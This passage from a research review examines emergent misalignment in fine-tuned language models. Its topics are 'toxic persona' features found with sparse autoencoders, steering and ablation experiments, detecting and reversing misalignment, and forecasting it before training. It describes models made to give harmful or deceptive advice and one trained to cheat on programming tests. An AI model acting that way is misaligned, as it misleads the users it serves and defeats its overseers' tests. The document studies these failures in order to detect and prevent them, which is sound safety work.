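| Top five heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
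| Five random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The finance and sports models evidently depend heavily on these heads, but more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained. The final test used only nine questions. All the example answers used to compute the three directions came from the medical model, which may have made the directions and the lists of heads more alike.

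### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

A difference between two averages does not reveal what the direction represents. Wang and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activity as a combination of many simpler features. It computes a list of feature values f from the activity h, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

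ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping nearly all feature values at zero for any one token. Each column of W_d is a direction in activity space, and there can be far more columns than dimensions. The autoencoder can therefore describe features in superposition, as long as few of them are active together. Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. These features may not be the variables the model uses, which is the problem of identifiability again.

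The OpenAI autoencoder had 2.1 million features and described activity in GPT-4o's middle layer. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and computed each feature's average change:

Δ_i = average of f_i after fine-tuning − average of f_i before

They averaged these changes over nine models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers and kept 1,000 features with large increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature's direction and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.

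The most powerful feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The second result is more informative because the researchers had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment in GPT-4o.

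The reasoning models gave some independent support for this interpretation. After training that rewarded wrong answers, they sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as having another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other tendencies.

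No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any model, and models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can pick up changes unrelated to misalignment. For example, fine-tuning on bad medical advice also exposes the model to a lot of medical text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good data from the same field, so that changes due to the topic cancel out.

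### Detection and reversal

In the OpenAI study, the average activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, the researchers had chosen the feature using some of the same models, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would separate other models.

A more useful test varied the share of bad data in the fine-tuning set. The model became misaligned when wrong answers made up 25 percent of the health data, or when insecure code made up 75 percent of the code data. In both cases, the toxic persona feature had already risen noticeably at 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. This model scored zero on the main misalignment questions but was more deceptive in other tests, so the feature indicated a problem that those questions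 did not detect.

Reversing the misalignment took little training. Wang and colleagues trained the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code for 35 more steps, with four examples per step. Misalignment fell to 0.1 percent when the new examples were secure code and to 0.5 percent when they were good health advice. After longer training, the model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code. Good health advice thus seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

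Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such reversals can depend largely on the length of the training answers. They alternated good and bad financial advice while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter open model. Emergent misalignment appeared as expected, and about 40 good examples seemed to remove it so thoroughly that further bad advice could not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

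They also tracked a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in later ones, even though the model's behaviour kept changing. A change in the weights that accompanies misalignment once may therefore not accompany it the next time.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

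A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. In later work, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues obtained such a model by adding a penalty to the training loss. In general form:

L = L_bad advice + λ E[ KL(p_original, p_new) ]

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Penalising this divergence on questions outside the training topic allows the model to change its medical answers but discourages other changes. This narrow solution also has its own direction in activation space, separate from that of the general solution.

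The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises their main finding, that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow data. It is also more stable when perturbed. This is a reason to expect ordinary training to favour a solution that changes unrelated answers, even though the data contains no unrelated questions. It also fits the idea of a persona, because strengthening one existing character makes all the bad medical answers more likely at once, while the narrow solution also has to distinguish medical questions from others.

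Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach better solutions by changing the learning schedule instead of adding a penalty. They found no run that was convincingly better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. The narrow solution exists, but changing the schedule does not seem to be enough to find it.

### Do all misaligned models use the same direction?

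Much of the evidence for a common direction comes from the medical, financial and sports datasets, which all consist of advice to a user. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result holds for other kinds of data. They included insecure code, unpopular aesthetic preferences (another dataset that causes misalignment), and versions of the medical and aesthetic data rewritten as Python functions. They computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model.

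| Pair of datasets | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice (Olmo) | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code (Olmo) | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code (Olmo) | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences (Qwen) | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code (Qwen) | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code (Qwen) | −0.12 |

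Rewriting the medical advice as code kept its content but made the direction much less similar. Misalignment also spread considerably less from datasets in code format than from the same content written as advice.

An ablation gave an even less favourable result. A version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. If that direction were irrelevant, removing it should have changed little. The published comparison does not include the removal of a random direction, so the rise could come from a specific effect on alignment or from general disruption.

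These results rule out one universal direction, at least when researchers compute it as a difference of averages. They don't rule out a common component, because the averages include everything that differs between good and bad answers. Suppose that m, s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, where m carries misalignment and the other two carry the styles of advice and code. Two models might have

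v₁ = m + 2s₁

v₂ = m + 2s₂

The cosine between them is 1/5 = 0.2, although both contain the same m. Ablating v₂ would remove only a fifth of the activity along m. The cosine can also be high when the directions share only style. If v₁ = m₁ + 2s and v₂ = m₂ + 2s, where m₁, m₂ and s are mutually perpendicular, the cosine is 0.8.

Nadaf tried to separate the content of an answer from the character of its speaker. He ran a 14-billion-parameter model on the same answer twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. The comparison gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, including code, before any harmful fine-tuning.

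The average overlap between topics was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. This is weak evidence on its own, since subspaces for formal and casual style overlapped even more (0.80). But the common persona subspace was mostly different from the common style subspace, with an overlap of only 0.18. This suggests that the original model represents reckless speakers somewhat similarly in code and in advice. The overlaps don't show whether fine-tuning on insecure code uses this similarity. On Nadaf's judged questions, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version (1.8 to 5.2 percent against 4.5 to 8.0 percent), so the original control result did not replicate there.

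### Steering, removal and natural causes

Adding a direction to a model's activity can produce a behaviour even if that direction isn't what normally produces it. In Nadaf's experiments, adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment from zero to 45.4 percent at the highest dose that left answers coherent, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The subspace is therefore sufficient to cause misalignment, but removing it from a fine-tuned model eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other parts of the activity, or the removal may have been too weak.

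The timing of the removal mattered a great deal. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activity throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5 percent. This is good evidence that misalignment normally develops through the subspace, but the random subspace probably carried much less activity, so removing it was a milder intervention. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with adherence to the narrow task falling from 90 percent to zero. The experiment therefore stopped the model from learning the narrow task at all, and did not show that it could learn the task without becoming misaligned on others.

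Editing the weights after training worked even worse. After Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream, the same amount of steering brought misalignment back, and about 97 percent of the persona activity lay inside the subspace he had tried to remove. He also cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a smaller model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, apparently because training compensated for the steering.

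Li and colleagues object more broadly to explaining emergent misalignment by an evil persona. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, answers tended to be less harmful when questions were further from the training data in activity space, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models. When the experimenters instead told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. Both sets of results would also be consistent with fine-tuning strengthening a persona mainly for questions that resemble the training data.

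Most of these tests used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o is the main exception, and Wang and colleagues point out that it was a fairly easy case, because the fine-tune was short and they already knew how to elicit the bad behaviour. The training data were also artificial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, fewer than 1 percent of its answers were misaligned unless the model had also become incoherent.

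### Forecasting the spread before fine-tuning

If the connection between topics exists in the original model, researchers might be able to predict the damage before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activity over the prompts in a harmful dataset and measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from this average. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. This figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model.

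Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the harm score by more than 50 points, but the correlation with distance was −0.12 at best. A direction fitted to harm scores predicted these changes much better (0.53 to 0.75). But fitting the direction requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot predict the changes before training.

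Nadaf used gradients instead. Let M be the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, measured by their log-probabilities, and let u be the first training step on a dataset. The quantity

R = ∇M · u

predicts how far this step moves the model towards the misaligned answer. It is the same kind of gradient product that predicts whether one task's training will help another. Across questions, R had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in M after up to 375 steps.

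But R mostly identified questions on which the model's preference was easy to change. Its values for insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by only about 7 percent. In a version that corrects for the size of the gradients, ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code. The method can predict which answers will change, but it distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless datasets.

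The broadest test of that second kind of forecast uses the training data and does not inspect the model's activity. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled over 5,000 cases from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. In each case the forecaster had to predict whether fine-tuning would clearly increase the behaviour. Language models asked directly did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined a language model's analysis of the data with base rates and the target model's prior behaviour reached an AUC of 0.80 on stronger models and datasets it had not seen. The study measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match its behaviour in conversation.

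Chen and colleagues mention one method that does use activity, but they did not include it in their comparison. Mengru Wang and others (2026) predict how a model would behave after training by averaging its representations of the candidate data and adding the result to its activity. Outsiders cannot do this with a proprietary model such as GPT-4.1, because they cannot access its activity. Running the method on the benchmark's open models would show whether looking inside a model works better than reading its training data.
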